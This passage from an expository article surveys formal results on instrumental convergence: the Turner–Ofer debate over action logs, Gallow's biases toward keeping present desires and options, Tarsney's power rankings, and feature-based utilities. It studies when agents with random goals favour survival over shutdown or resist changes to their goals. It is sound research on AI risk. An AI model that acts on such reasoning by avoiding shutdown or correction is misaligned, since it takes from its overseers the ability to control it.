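Ofer objected that Turner was treating the log as something special. If a robot were in a room with a security camera, and the recorded video were part of the state, the video would record the robot's actions just as the log does. Turner answered that a destroyed robot can no longer affect the video, so the usual arguments for survival apply, whereas the log, by assumption, keeps recording the agent's choices even after an explosion has destroyed the agent's body.

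In response, Ofer replaced the explosion with a box. The robot inside cannot affect anything outside the box, but the logger can still detect and record every action it chooses. If the box is a small enough part of the world, being inside it is equivalent to shutdown for most purposes.

In the two-pixel camera example, the destroyed robot corresponds to the row in which the agent stops choosing at once, where death leaves one history and survival leaves four. The boxed robot corresponds to the row in which the agent keeps choosing, where death and survival each leave four. Cases in between are also possible. If a sensor in the box reports only how many times the dead agent pressed the second button, death leaves three distinguishable histories (0, 1 or 2 presses), and survival is optimal in four sevenths of the variants.

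Turner also argued that a log makes it easy to reward any behaviour, since the designer can give a reward of 1 if the log begins with the desired actions and 0 otherwise. He said this is harder without a log, and challenged Ofer to write a reward function over ordinary Pac-Man states that makes the player begin by circling the level counterclockwise. Ofer replied that how easily one can write such a function does not affect what most objectives favour.

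By that point Ofer and Turner agreed on most of the mathematics. Ofer accepted that when an agent can lose its influence over the state, the states do not form a regular tree, and that keeping this influence generally goes with having more power. Turner accepted that a complete log removes instrumental convergence for arbitrary goals, but he expected the goals people actually give agents to have enough structure for it to appear in practice, even in an environment with a log.

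Turner and Ofer's remaining disagreement was largely about what instrumental convergence means. Turner used the term for a claim about most objectives over a given set of states. Ofer meant Bostrom's informal idea and wanted to weight each goal by the probability that a real AI system would pursue it, which would favour simple goals. On that definition an idle log should make almost no difference, but neither worked out what such a weighting would imply.

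### When the present reveals the past

Ofer pointed out that an environment can act as an action log without containing a device that records actions. It does so if someone who knows its rules could work out the agent's full sequence of actions from the present state. Ofer thought this plausible for environments as complex as the real world.

Deterministic environments that are reversible in time, meaning that each state has only one possible predecessor, meet this condition unless two actions have exactly the same effect. From the last state, we can identify the state before it, and if different actions in that earlier state lead to different results, we can also identify the action. Repeating this step recovers the whole sequence of actions, so two different sequences can never end in the same state, and the states form a regular tree. If two actions have exactly the same effect, we cannot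 tell from any later state which one the agent chose.

Being able to undo actions is a different property, and it makes different paths lead to the same state. While the two-pixel camera works, the agent can undo any flip by pressing the same button again. Starting from 01, it can flip pixel 1 twice or pixel 2 twice. Either way, it ends with a working camera showing 01, and the final state doesn't reveal which pixel it flipped.

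Classical mechanics is reversible in Ofer's sense, because the positions and velocities of all particles at one moment determine their past as well as their future. The list of atom positions in Ofer's world would strictly need to include velocities too, since the same atoms could be in the same places but moving differently.

With full observation, reversible dynamics make the power-seeking tendency disappear, just as recording the agent's actions does. Turner noted that reversibility doesn't have this effect without full observation.

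The frozen camera example shows why. Suppose each button press leaves a physical trace, such as a slightly warmer switch, and no trace is ever lost. The four ways of pressing buttons after the freeze then lead to four different states of the world. If the agent observes the traces, a utility over its observations can distinguish all four, and survival is optimal in half of the variants. If the agent sees only the image, all four produce the observations 10, 10, 10, even though the world still contains a record of the choices, and survival is again optimal in four fifths of the variants.

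Partial observation has this effect only when the utility depends on what the agent observes. A reward that depends on the hidden traces can still distinguish the four states. If the environment is deterministic and the agent knows its rules, the agent can plan for such a reward without seeing the traces, and the count remains even.

### Where the agent's computer fits

If a shutdown stops the computer that runs the agent, the agent can make no further choices, and only one future follows. Reversible dynamics do not change this, because they only preserve the differences between choices the agent can make. Ofer raised this problem while discussing the salesperson, asking how the rule for the next state applies when the agent's computer is down. Ofer left the question open and introduced the text that appears by magic to avoid it. Turner agreed that it was a complication and was fairly confident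 that his measure of power would give sensible results once someone had found an appropriate model.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls agents like AIXI "dualistic" because they exist outside their environment and interact with it only in fixed ways. A real agent is smaller than its environment and is made of the same kinds of parts. The proof of the even split assumes a dualistic agent, which makes a choice at every step whatever happens in the environment.

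A modeller can relax this assumption by giving the agent a single, empty action after shutdown. Shutdown then leaves one history, and the tendency to survive returns. But the modeller must clearly define when the agent is off, and *Embedded Agency* notes that a large environment might contain other copies of the agent, in which case the agent would have no well-defined channel for its actions. Suppose a backup copy of the camera agent starts up one step after the original shuts down and makes the last choice. If the history records that choice as the agent's own, shutdown leaves two histories, and survival is optimal in two thirds of the variants. Otherwise, shutdown leaves one history, and survival is optimal in four fifths.

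In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state precisely the ways people say AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent, and to prove that these failures occur. They focus on a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions as well as its percepts.

The agent's beliefs about its own shutdown also matter, because it chooses among the histories it thinks it can bring about. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* proves that AIXI's estimate of the chance of death approaches 0 along the history it actually experiences, whatever the true chance is. AIXI may still assign a high probability to death after actions it has not taken.

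An agent can also be wrong about how shutdown would affect its choices. Suppose the camera agent has an arbitrary utility over action-observation histories and expects to keep pressing buttons after the freeze, although its computer would stop. It then expects four possible histories whether or not it flips pixel 1, so it flips the pixel in half of the variants. With a correct model, it would flip the pixel in only a fifth of them.

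## Chance, and options that cannot be matched

The counts for the two-pixel camera depend on outcomes being certain, which lets a relabelling swap any history with any other. When chance affects what the agent observes, a relabelling can change which histories a lottery contains but not the lottery's probabilities, so some sets of options cannot be matched.

### Two colours against three

A commenter under Turner's 2021 post on histories gave an example in which no relabelling can match the options. Flipping pixel 1 also turns on an orange or purple light at random, while flipping pixel 2 turns on a red, green or blue one. Suppose that in the two-pixel camera the light comes on at the end of the episode, when the agent has no choices left, and that utility depends on the images and the light. Death then leads to a single lottery, which gives two histories a probability of 1/2 each. Survival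 offers four lotteries, one for each sequence of images, and each gives three histories a probability of 1/3. Relabelling can't turn a lottery over two histories into a lottery over three, so neither set of options contains a copy of the other.

Turner conceded that when chance is involved, a permutation is needed to show that the two sets are similar. He added that a result covering every pair of sets would prove far too much.

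A reduced version of the example shows why. Suppose a survivor can produce only one sequence of images, so that each side offers one lottery. If one history is worth 1 and all others 0, three variants put the 1 on a surviving history and two put it on a history that follows death, so the variants favour survival by three to two. If one history is worth 0 and all others 1, the side with the 0 is worse, so the variants favour death by three to two. No theorem about all utility functions could therefore prove that one side is favoured in this example.

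Copies exist again when the same noise follows both choices. Suppose the light can be orange or purple regardless of which pixel the agent flips first. An involution can then swap the frozen images with one of the surviving sequences while keeping the light's colour the same. Each of the four surviving sequences has such an involution, and each involution maps the whole menu onto itself. At least four fifths of the variants therefore weakly favour survival, the same bound as without the light.

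The match has to be exact. If the light is orange with probability 51% after death and 50% after survival, no relabelling works and the theorem gives no bound. But a difference of one percentage point can hardly affect what most agents would do. Tarsney notes that the probability of a random agent choosing an option varies continuously with the lotteries the option makes available. So there may still be a strong tendency even where the theorem gives no bound.

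### Averaging

Measuring the tendency without copies requires a stronger assumption about the utilities. Suppose each history's utility is drawn independently from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The percentages below for the camera and similar examples were calculated from this assumption and are not published results.

The expected utility of a lottery is then also normal with mean 0. Its standard deviation is √(p₁² + p₂² + …), where p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities of the histories. This is 1 for a lottery that gives one history for sure, 0.71 for two histories with probability 1/2 each, and 0.58 for three with probability 1/3 each. Good and bad histories partly cancel, so a lottery over many histories is rarely very good or very bad.

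In the commenter's example, this slightly reduces the advantage of survival. The survivor's four lotteries vary less in value than the single lottery after death, and survival is best in about 77% of draws instead of 80%.

The effect can be much larger. One example compares a single certain history with 10,000 lotteries, each of which gives equal probability to 100 histories of its own. Each lottery's expected utility has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1. The highest of 10,000 independent normal draws is on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the best lottery has an expected utility of about 0.385. The certain history's utility has a standard deviation of 1 and is below 0.385 in about 65% of draws, so the larger set contains the best option about 65% of the time. If its 10,000 options had been certain histories, it would have contained the best option in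 10,000 of every 10,001 draws.

Adding more lotteries of this kind helps very slowly, and winning 90% of the time would take about 10³⁷ of them. In the example of the webcam with 10,000 pixels, death was better than flipping pixel 2 in about one in 10¹⁹⁶ variants. If one of 100 lights came on at random after the survivor's last choice, and none came on after death, death would be better in about one in 700 draws.

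These figures also depend on the distribution of utilities, which did not matter when outcomes were certain and there were no ties. The table compares the same certain history with the same 10,000 lotteries under other assumptions:

| Utilities of the histories | Larger set strictly better | Certain history strictly better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reachable history worth 1, the rest 0 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | 0% |
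| Independent normal | 65% | 35% | 0% |
| Independent uniform between 0 and 1 | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| Half worth 1, half worth 0 | 50% | 50% | almost 0% |
| Nine tenths worth 1, the rest 0 | 10% | 69% | 21% |

In the last row, nearly every history satisfies the agent. In nine draws out of ten, the certain history is worth 1, and a lottery can equal that only if all 100 of its histories are worth 1. So an agent with these goals usually prefers the single certain option to any of the 10,000 uncertain ones.

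Averaging has this effect only if the agent cannot respond to the chance event. If the light in the commenter's example comes on with the first image, a survivor can choose a different sequence of images for each colour. Its expected utility is then the average, over the three colours, of the utility of the best of four sequences. Survival is best in about 90% of draws, more than without any light.

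### Equal numbers of options

When histories record actions and the environment is deterministic, death and survival each leave four possible histories, and each option is best in half of the variants. Turner guessed that stochastic environments would not produce interesting instrumental convergence either, though he noted that whether the theorems apply depends on the details. He is right if the same noise follows both first actions, because the swap used to prove the even split still works in that case.

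The split between death and survival can become uneven when chance affects one side more than the other. Suppose the camera freezes after death but keeps working after survival, and a working camera ends the episode by showing a light in one of four equally likely colours. Each side still has four action sequences. Each sequence after death leads to a single history, whose utility has a standard deviation of 1, while each sequence after survival leads to a lottery over four histories, which reduces the standard deviation of its expected utility to 0.5. The largest of four normal draws averages about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the best option has an average utility of about 1.03 after death and 0.51 after survival. Death is best for about 74% of sampled utility functions. If the light appears on the frozen camera instead, survival is best for about 74%.

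The same reasoning applies whenever two branches have equal numbers of options and one branch is more random. Each branch needs at least two options, because with only one on each, the more random option is as likely to be better as worse. So even when utilities depend on actions, agents can predictably tend towards the less random branch. This tendency favours survival only where shutdown is the more random outcome.

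### Three biases in randomly chosen desires

J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, proves a general version of this tendency and finds two others. He assumes that an agent's desires assign a number to each of finitely many "worlds", and asks which acts would be rational if those desires were chosen at random. He calls one of n available acts a convergent means if the agent's probability of choosing it is greater than 1/n. This standard is weak, since the agent may still be unlikely to choose that act.

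A world in this model can be a whole history. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft that he discussed with readers online, Gallow explained that a world includes all of history. He distinguishes "small world" decisions, in which the same world could follow two acts, from "grand world" decisions, in which it could not. The camera agent's first choice is a small world decision if outcomes are last images, because 10 can be the last image after either flip. It is a grand world decision if outcomes are histories, whether or not the histories include actions. Gallow argues that real agents face grand world decisions, because an agent may care about how it reaches a result as well as the result.

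He calls desires "sampled randomly" if they meet these conditions:

- No world has a higher expected value than another.
- Each world's value is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short by it.
- The value of one world gives no information about the value of any other.
- The values follow continuous distributions, which rules out ties.

If the values also come from a single normal distribution, he calls the desires "sampled normally".

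With randomly sampled desires, the agent is as likely to prefer any one act to another as the reverse, however different their consequences. This result compares only two plans at a time, so it is compatible with the finding that survival is best in four fifths of the camera's variants. The frozen history beats any particular surviving history half the time, but it loses more often to the best of the four. A reader of the draft similarly argued that instrumental convergence concerns whether the best plan contains a particular early step, which comparing plans in pairs does not settle.

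Gallow's bias against chance requires normally sampled desires and a grand world decision. The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is then proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, the quantity used in the calculations above. The larger the standard deviation, the more likely the act is to be the best, and also the worst. In his illustration with three acts, the agent chooses the least chancy one about 38% of the time, the next 33% and the most chancy 29%. He also proves that with n acts in a grand world decision, the agent chooses each with probability at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

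The size of the bias depends on the options, and it can be much larger than in the illustration. In the comparison with 10,000 lotteries, the certain history is best in 35% of draws, about 3,500 times as often as it would be if every option were equally likely to be best.

Gallow derives a bias towards keeping present desires from a two-stage decision. The agent can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. In the grand world version, it may also care about whether its desires change, so it compares one world (changed desires and a) with the better of two others (unchanged desires with a or with b). Gallow concludes that it keeps its desires more than half the time. If all the values come from the same distribution, the figure is two thirds, because each of the three worlds is equally likely to be the best. The bias arises for the same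 reason as the camera agent's tendency to survive, since keeping present desires leaves two outcomes reachable instead of one.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence (2025)* disputes the underlying idea that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take a required means to one of its goals, because it no longer has that goal. This objection weakens Gallow's calculation less than it weakens the claim that rationality always requires goal preservation. His agent compares the two futures before any change, using the desires it has then, and usually finds the future with more options better.

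The bias towards having more choices later appears in a game in which the agent can either take each day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Every plan except taking the first prize begins by waiting, so with ten prizes and equally distributed values, the agent waits on the first day with probability 90%. Gallow finds the bias in agents that choose a whole plan at the start and stick to it, and also in agents that predict their own later choices and work backwards.

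Gallow stresses that this bias is not towards survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so he concludes that an agent with random desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option. Even if the game lasts at most two rounds, an agent whose utilities are drawn independently from a normal distribution starts by playing about 64% of the time.

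### What Gallow does not find

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. Enhancement may leave more to chance, since an agent cannot easily predict what it will choose once it is more intelligent. He is also cautious about the claim that random desires would lead an agent to eliminate humanity. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of trying to bring it about would depend on how people responded. Such a world might also give the agent fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions. He concludes that the three biases at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of machine superintelligence.

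The biases can also oppose each other. In the discussion of the draft, Gallow said that more plans begin with power-seeking steps, which favours those steps, but that these plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He had no idea which effect would be larger in a realistic decision. In the camera example with recorded actions, the two effects nearly cancel if a light showing one of four colours at random comes on with the first image after survival. The survivor then has 4⁴ = 256 plans, because it can choose among four sequences of actions for each colour, while a dead agent has only four. But each of the survivor's plans leads to a lottery over four histories, and survival is best in about 51% of draws.

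Several readers objected to the assumption that the value of one world gives no information about the value of another, because similar worlds should have similar values. Such similarity also affects the averaging calculation. Suppose half the variance in a history's utility comes from the images, which are the same within each of the 10,000 lotteries, and half comes from the light. The larger set then wins in more than 99% of draws instead of 65%. If the agent doesn't care about the light at all, it treats each lottery as a certain outcome, and the larger set again wins in 10,000 of every 10,001 draws. Averaging therefore weakens the tendency to keep options open only to the extent that the agent cares about the differences chance makes.

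One reader proposed a deterministic environment and argued that most random goals in it would favour acquiring better technology early. A thousand numbers describe the world, and each action changes one of them by 0.01. An early action, "improve technology", allows later changes of 0.1 without altering how many actions are available. The reader suggested drawing the utilities from a Gaussian process (a kind of random function) or another distribution with very few built-in assumptions, and acknowledged that the result depends somewhat on this choice. If every trajectory has an independent value, improving technology has no advantage, because each first action leaves the same number of trajectories. But if nearby trajectories have similar values, as under many Gaussian processes, larger changes let the agent reach more varied values, and the best of these is likely to be higher.

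### Ranking positions by power

Gallow obtains numbers by making specific assumptions about desires. Tarsney assumes much less, mainly symmetry between outcomes, and asks whether one position can give an agent more power than another whatever its goals. His agent moves through a finite decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy produces a lottery over final outcomes, and the agent may also choose its actions at random. He identifies an agent's power with the set of lotteries it can bring about, and compares these sets in four ways:

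| Relation | When the first position is more powerful | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery the second does, and more | More likely than not |
| Interiority | The second position's lotteries all lie strictly inside the first's set | Certain (probability 1) |
| Permuted inclusion | Inclusion holds after a relabelling of outcomes | At least as likely as not |
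| Permuted interiority | Interiority holds after a relabelling | More likely than not |

A set of lotteries lies strictly inside a larger one if the agent could start from any lottery in the smaller set, shift a little probability from any possible outcome to any other, and still have a lottery in the larger set. If the agent prefers some outcomes to others, it can always do better than the smaller set allows by shifting probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It will therefore accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position.

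Tarsney's framework allows any finite set of outcomes, so outcomes can be whole histories, but most of these relations then stop applying. Two first actions that lead to different histories have no lottery in common, so neither action's set of lotteries can include the other's. If any history is impossible, the agent cannot shift probability towards it, so the agent's set of lotteries has no interior under his formal definition. The same problem affects his argument that free information increases power, which relies on the agent being able to ignore what it learns and keep every lottery it had before. But when outcomes are whole histories, what the agent learns becomes part of the history, and it can no longer bring about a history in which it didn't look.

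Permuted inclusion, which is close to requiring that one set contain a copy of the other, still applies. But Tarsney shows that, for outcomes in general, it guarantees only a tie. In his counterexample, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower two, so going down is more powerful. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and the two preferences are equally likely.

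The counterexample works because both directions lead to the same outcomes. When outcomes are whole histories and the two branches have none in common, the larger set is more likely to beat the smaller one than to lose to it. The larger set contains a copy of the smaller set, and each of these two is equally likely to beat the other. The larger set also contains a lottery outside the copy, and some utilities rank that lottery above the smaller set and the smaller set above the copy. These cases add to the larger set's chance of winning, and they have positive probability under Tarsney's assumptions because the utilities on the two branches can vary separately.

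Many options remain unranked. In the example with two colours against three, no lottery that follows survival gives any history a probability above 1/3, and choosing between these lotteries at random only lowers the probabilities. Relabelling therefore can't produce the two probabilities of 1/2 that follow death, so permuted inclusion doesn't hold in either direction.

Tarsney proves that no improved definition could fill all such gaps. Suppose there are five possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the other four with probability 1/4 each. Another lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 3/7, leaving the others at 1/7 each. If an agent values one outcome at 0 and the others at 1, the first position guarantees a value of 1, while the second has an expected value of 6/7. If it values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, the expected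 values are 1/4 and 3/7. Without knowing how common each kind of agent is, we can't tell which position more agents would choose. So no complete ranking of positions by power can also predict, for every pair, which position agents with unknown goals are more likely to choose.

He thinks convergence could still be informative about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position has a higher expected utility for any agent than absolute power, and nearly absolute power comes close. He concedes that absolute power may be impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough, and treating each whole history as a separate outcome is an extreme case of this. After its first observation, an agent can no longer bring about any history that begins differently, so it cannot have absolute power over histories, however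 much it controls the future.

### Later replies

Thorstad takes Gallow's results as evidence that an argument for dangerous power-seeking needs substantial assumptions about the agents. Thorstad adds that these assumptions should cover how the systems work, what they can learn and how developers train them. *The Veto Variable (2026)*, a paper on human override as a cost to AI agents, also reads Gallow as finding biases rather than guarantees, and treats the size of those biases as an open question. The calculations above suggest that the size depends on how the utilities are distributed, since the same options can produce a majority of 99.9999% or a minority of 10%.

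Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, argues that Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne have not shown that extremely powerful AI systems would engage in destructive conflict with humanity. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that an AI system might want power without wanting it enough to cause extinction. Citing Gallow and Tarsney, they say that researchers are still investigating how strong convergence arguments are. They suggest that the results would be stronger if one assumed a hostile environment, in which people constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals. For their own argument, they need instrumental convergence to lower the probability that alignment succeeds by only a few percentage points.

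Tarsney also doubts that exact probabilities matter much for assessing risk, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. He thinks it would be more useful to know how often such an agent would seek power when it is unlikely to succeed and would lose a lot by failing. Calculating that would require a well-supported distribution over the goals of actual systems and an estimate of the risks they would face.

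## Restricting or weighting the utilities

Tarsney called for a well-supported distribution over goals, which would give some permutations of a utility function more probability than others. Turner pointed out in 2022 that the objectives people write reward a few observable things, such as the dots Pac-Man eats or the touchdowns a football program scores. Most permutations of such an objective would give a high value to one situation and a low value to a similar one, following no simple rule. In an environment with a trillion states, no designer could set every state's reward independently. To account for this, a count of utilities can exclude those nobody would specify, or include them all and weight some more than others.

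### Permutations that stay in the class

When a designer can choose only some utility functions, Turner and Tadepalli count only the variants in each orbit that belong to this restricted class. The original proof starts with a utility that strictly favours A and uses n permutations to produce n different variants that favour B. The same proof works for a restricted class if the class always contains these n variants. At least n/(n+1) of the variants in the class then weakly favour B. The class of all utility functions meets this condition because it is closed under every permutation.

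In the Pac-Man example, n is 2 because death can swap values with either the cherry or the apple. If the designer would never give the apple the highest value, four of the six variants remain, two in which death is best and two in which the cherry is. When death is best, swapping its value with the apple's would produce an excluded variant, so only the swap with the cherry is left. So n falls to 1, and survival is best in only half of the remaining variants.

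The condition applies only to utilities that favour A. Suppose the class contains just three variants, which give death, the cherry and the apple the values (10, 5, 0), (5, 10, 0) and (0, 5, 10). Swapping death and the apple in (5, 10, 0) gives (0, 10, 5), which is outside the class. This doesn't violate the condition, because (5, 10, 0) favours survival. Only (10, 5, 0) favours death, and both of its swaps stay in the class, so survival is best in two of the three variants.

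Adding utilities that favour survival therefore never breaks the condition, but adding one that favours death can, unless its n partners are also added to the class. Turner judged, without proof, that the ways people specify objectives are expressive enough for the condition to hold where it matters.

### Why ignoring the actions creates a tendency

The condition also explains why discarding information can either create or weaken the tendency to survive. Moving from action-observation histories to observation histories creates a tendency where there was none, while moving from observation histories to last states weakens it.

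According to Turner, requiring utilities to ignore actions breaks the symmetry that produced the even split, because the swap behind that symmetry can turn a utility that ignores actions into one that depends on them.

Other permutations do stay in the class. In the two-pixel camera, for example, we can swap the values of the eight histories that show 10, 10, 10 (one for each sequence of actions) with those of the eight that show 01, 11, 01. There is one such swap for each of the four surviving image sequences, and each turns any utility in the class that strictly favours death into one that strictly favours survival. The condition therefore holds with n = 4 when A is death and B is survival, but it fails when A and B are reversed, because no permutation that stays in the class turns every utility that favours survival into one that favours death.

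The table shows what happens in the camera example as utilities depend on less and less of the history, assuming that no two distinguishable outcomes have the same value.

| What the utility can depend on | Outcomes after death | Outcomes after survival | Survival optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and images | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| All the images | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| The last image, and whether the camera is frozen | 1 | 2 | 67% |
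| Only whether the camera is frozen | 1 | 1 | 50% |

If a utility ignores some information, histories that differ only in that information get the same value and count as one outcome. Ignoring the actions merges the four histories after death into one. It merges none of the histories after survival, because a working camera's images already show which buttons the agent pressed. Ignoring the earlier images has the opposite effect, merging four surviving histories into two and leaving the single history with a frozen image unchanged. Discarding information can therefore strengthen or weaken the tendency toward survival, depending on whether survival or death loses more outcomes.

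Before he extended the theorems to histories, Turner had guessed that reward functions tend more towards power-seeking than arbitrary utilities over the history of a universe. He mentioned three possible reasons: rewards usually add up over time, depend on what the agent observes, and reflect the agent's own vantage point. In the camera example, the 69% for added-up rewards lies between the 50% for action-observation histories and the 80% for observation histories. Restricting utilities to added-up rewards can therefore appear to create the tendency if one starts from action-observation histories, or to weaken it if one starts from observation histories.

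Adding or removing detail evenly does not change the guarantee. In an earlier post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner noted that more precise sensors might double the number of outcomes, from one after death and n after survival to two and 2n, which leaves the bound unchanged. A commenter replied that the ratio changes if only one side gains detail. A modeller who knows one part of an environment well and the rest only roughly would then find that most goals favour the familiar part. Turner agreed that his argument assumed an even level of detail.

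### Objectives built from features

A feature is a number that describes a state or a history, such as how many keys the agent holds. In the simplest kind of feature-based objective, the reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the designer chooses only the weights. Turner warned in *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets* that permuting the rewards of such an objective may produce an objective that no choice of weights can express. He later solved this by permuting the weights instead.

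He illustrated this with a small grid in which the agent maximises its long-run average reward. If it goes left, it can stay permanently on an empty square or a triangle, and if it goes right, on an empty square, a circle or a star. When each square has its own reward, the right side contains one full copy of the left side's options, so the theorem guarantees that at least half of the variants weakly favour going right.

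Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape the agent is standing on, with one weight each for triangles, circles and stars. An empty square is worth 0 on either side, however we rearrange the weights. Swapping the triangle's weight with the circle's matches the options on the left to two of the three on the right, and so does swapping the triangle's weight with the star's. The right side therefore contains two copies of the left, and the guarantee rises to two thirds. This is higher than the three fifths that Turner's conjectured fractional law would give for separate rewards, because the empty squares are now a single outcome that both sides offer, and the remaining options are one shape on the left and two on the right.

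The two thirds is a lower bound because of ties. If all three weights are different and at least one is positive, exactly two thirds of the variants strictly favour going right and the rest strictly favour going left. If all three are negative, the agent does best on an empty square, which it can find on either side, so it is indifferent in all six variants.

Turner also gave a test for when a symmetry between states carries over to features. Swapping states and then reading off the feature must always give the same result as reading off the feature and then swapping features. For example, if we swap the triangle's square with the circle's, the square that replaces the triangle's has the shape "circle". Reading off "triangle" first and then swapping the two labels also gives "circle". When the test is met, a match between sets of states gives a match between sets of features, and the ordinary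 theorems apply to the weights.

A utility that ignores the camera agent's actions, so that its features are the images, fails this test. The swap that balanced the count exchanges the action sequence 1, 1, 1 with 2, 1, 1, which changes the images from 10, 10, 10 to 01, 11, 01. It also exchanges 1, 1, 2 with 2, 1, 2, which changes the images from 10, 10, 10 to 01, 11, 10. No relabelling of image sequences can match this swap, because it would have to send 10, 10, 10 to two different sequences.

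### When no exchange of weights works

The match between features can fail even in a very regular environment. Suppose the features are an agent's coordinates x and y, and the reward is α₁x + α₂y. In one of Turner's examples, the agent ends at (0, 1) if it goes up and can end at (1, 0) if it goes right. Swapping the two weights turns any reward that strictly favours going up into one that strictly favours going right, so at least half of the variants weakly favour going right.

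In his next example, going left lets the agent end at (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and going right lets it end at (1, 0) or (1, 1). Swapping x and y does not turn one side into the other, even though they look like mirror images, because it sends (−1, 0) to (0, −1), which is on neither side. If both weights are −1, the rewards are 1 and 2 on the left and −1 and −2 on the right. Swapping equal weights changes nothing, so going left is optimal in the whole orbit. Going left is also optimal for any other two negative weights, and going right is optimal for any two positive weights, so neither direction can be optimal for most variants of every reward function.

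Reversing the signs of both weights does exchange the two sides, but it is not a permutation. Someone who thinks each pair of weights is exactly as likely as the same pair with reversed signs should expect the agent to go left half the time. But if we know that the designer rewards both coordinates, we can be certain that the agent will go right.

Turner concluded that an agent whose weights are all negative will seek negative feature values or, if it can't reach any, a state in which every feature is zero. He applied this to the strategy game StarCraft II, where the agent's reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If the weights are negative, the agent can build one or two units, run out of resources and stop, so it doesn't need power.

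A commenter doubted that this holds for similar games. A player who started with a huge stock of resources would need many buildings to spend it quickly, and might want to cripple an opponent who could interfere. Turner accepted that such games would reward seeking power, but said that StarCraft II as people play it does not start players with so many resources. Another commenter had mentioned a chess variant in which each player tries to force the other to deliver checkmate. The first half of a game looks much like ordinary chess, because a player needs a dominant position to force the opponent to do anything.

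The two-pixel camera also shows that disliking a feature need not favour death. (The camera figures that follow are calculated from the definitions, not taken from published results.) Let the only feature be the total number of lit pixels (pixels showing 1) across the three images. The frozen history has 3, and the surviving histories have 4, 4, 2 and 2. An agent that wants more lit pixels can get 4 by surviving, and one that wants fewer can get 2, so every nonzero weight favours survival.

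A match between features is sufficient for the tendency to favour survival, but the case with a separate weight for each pixel shows that it isn't necessary. We can describe each history by a pair of numbers, the steps for which pixel 1 is lit and the steps for which pixel 2 is lit. The frozen history gives (3, 0), and the surviving histories give (1, 3), (2, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 2). Swapping the weights would match (3, 0) to (0, 3), which no surviving history gives, so there is no exact match. Even so, a direct calculation shows that swapping the weights turns every choice of weights that favours death into one that favours survival. If the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0, survival is best about 60% of the time.

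Features can also weaken the tendency. In Turner's example, one feature equals 1 if the agent is dead and the other equals 1 if it is alive. Swapping their weights pairs each objective that favours death with one that favours survival, so the ratio is 1 to 1, even where separate rewards would favour survival by 1,000 to 1 or more. Like the last row of the table, this objective treats everything a survivor could do as one outcome. But a designer who used these features would presumably have a definite view on which deserved more weight, so an even count would be a poor forecast.

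### Utilities over policies

Turner also published a post in 2021 about corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. A commenter on the post considered utilities that depend on both the agent's policy and its observations. The policy and observations together determine the actions, so such a utility can distinguish everything that a utility over action-observation histories can. The commenter concluded that instrumental convergence disappears for these utilities too. The argument requires that changing one action in one situation always turns an available policy into another available policy, and that the environment does not react to the policy itself, for example by predicting it.

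In the camera example, a deterministic policy based on the images chooses a button in each of six situations: at the start, after 10, after 01, and after each of the three possible pairs of images. There are 2⁶ = 64 such policies, and 32 of them flip pixel 1 first. Each of these has a counterpart that differs only in flipping pixel 2 first, so survival is best in half of the variants without ties. If the utility depends on the policy only through the images it produces, the 32 policies that lead to death count as one outcome. The other 32 count as four outcomes, with eight policies each, and survival is again best in 80% of the variants.

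The commenter thought that utilities over action-observation histories were too broad, because they can rank action sequences that have identical effects. The commenter also thought they were too narrow, because they can't express whether people control an agent. That depends on what would have happened if people had tried to stop it, and a history records only what did happen. A utility over policies could express this, because a policy also determines what the agent would have done in situations that never arose.

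Turner replied with a utility over action-observation histories that partly solves the problem without counterfactuals. It assigns 0 to any history in which the agent takes an action that disables correction, and a positive reward that depends on the last state to every other history. He called this "hacky" because it rules out the bad action directly. The utility gives the agent no reason to seek correction, and manipulating people could still be among the agent's best options.

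### Simplicity and the cost of naming a partner

Restricting a class amounts to giving every utility a weight of 0 or 1, and the argument also works with other weights. Suppose each utility that favours death has n partners that favour survival, no two utilities share a partner, and each partner has at least a fraction ε of the original's weight. The utilities that favour survival then have at least nε times the total weight of those that favour death, so survival keeps its majority if ε is greater than 1/n. For the two-pixel camera, each partner needs more than a quarter of the original's weight. For the 10,000-pixel webcam, a fraction of 10⁻¹⁹⁵ is enough.

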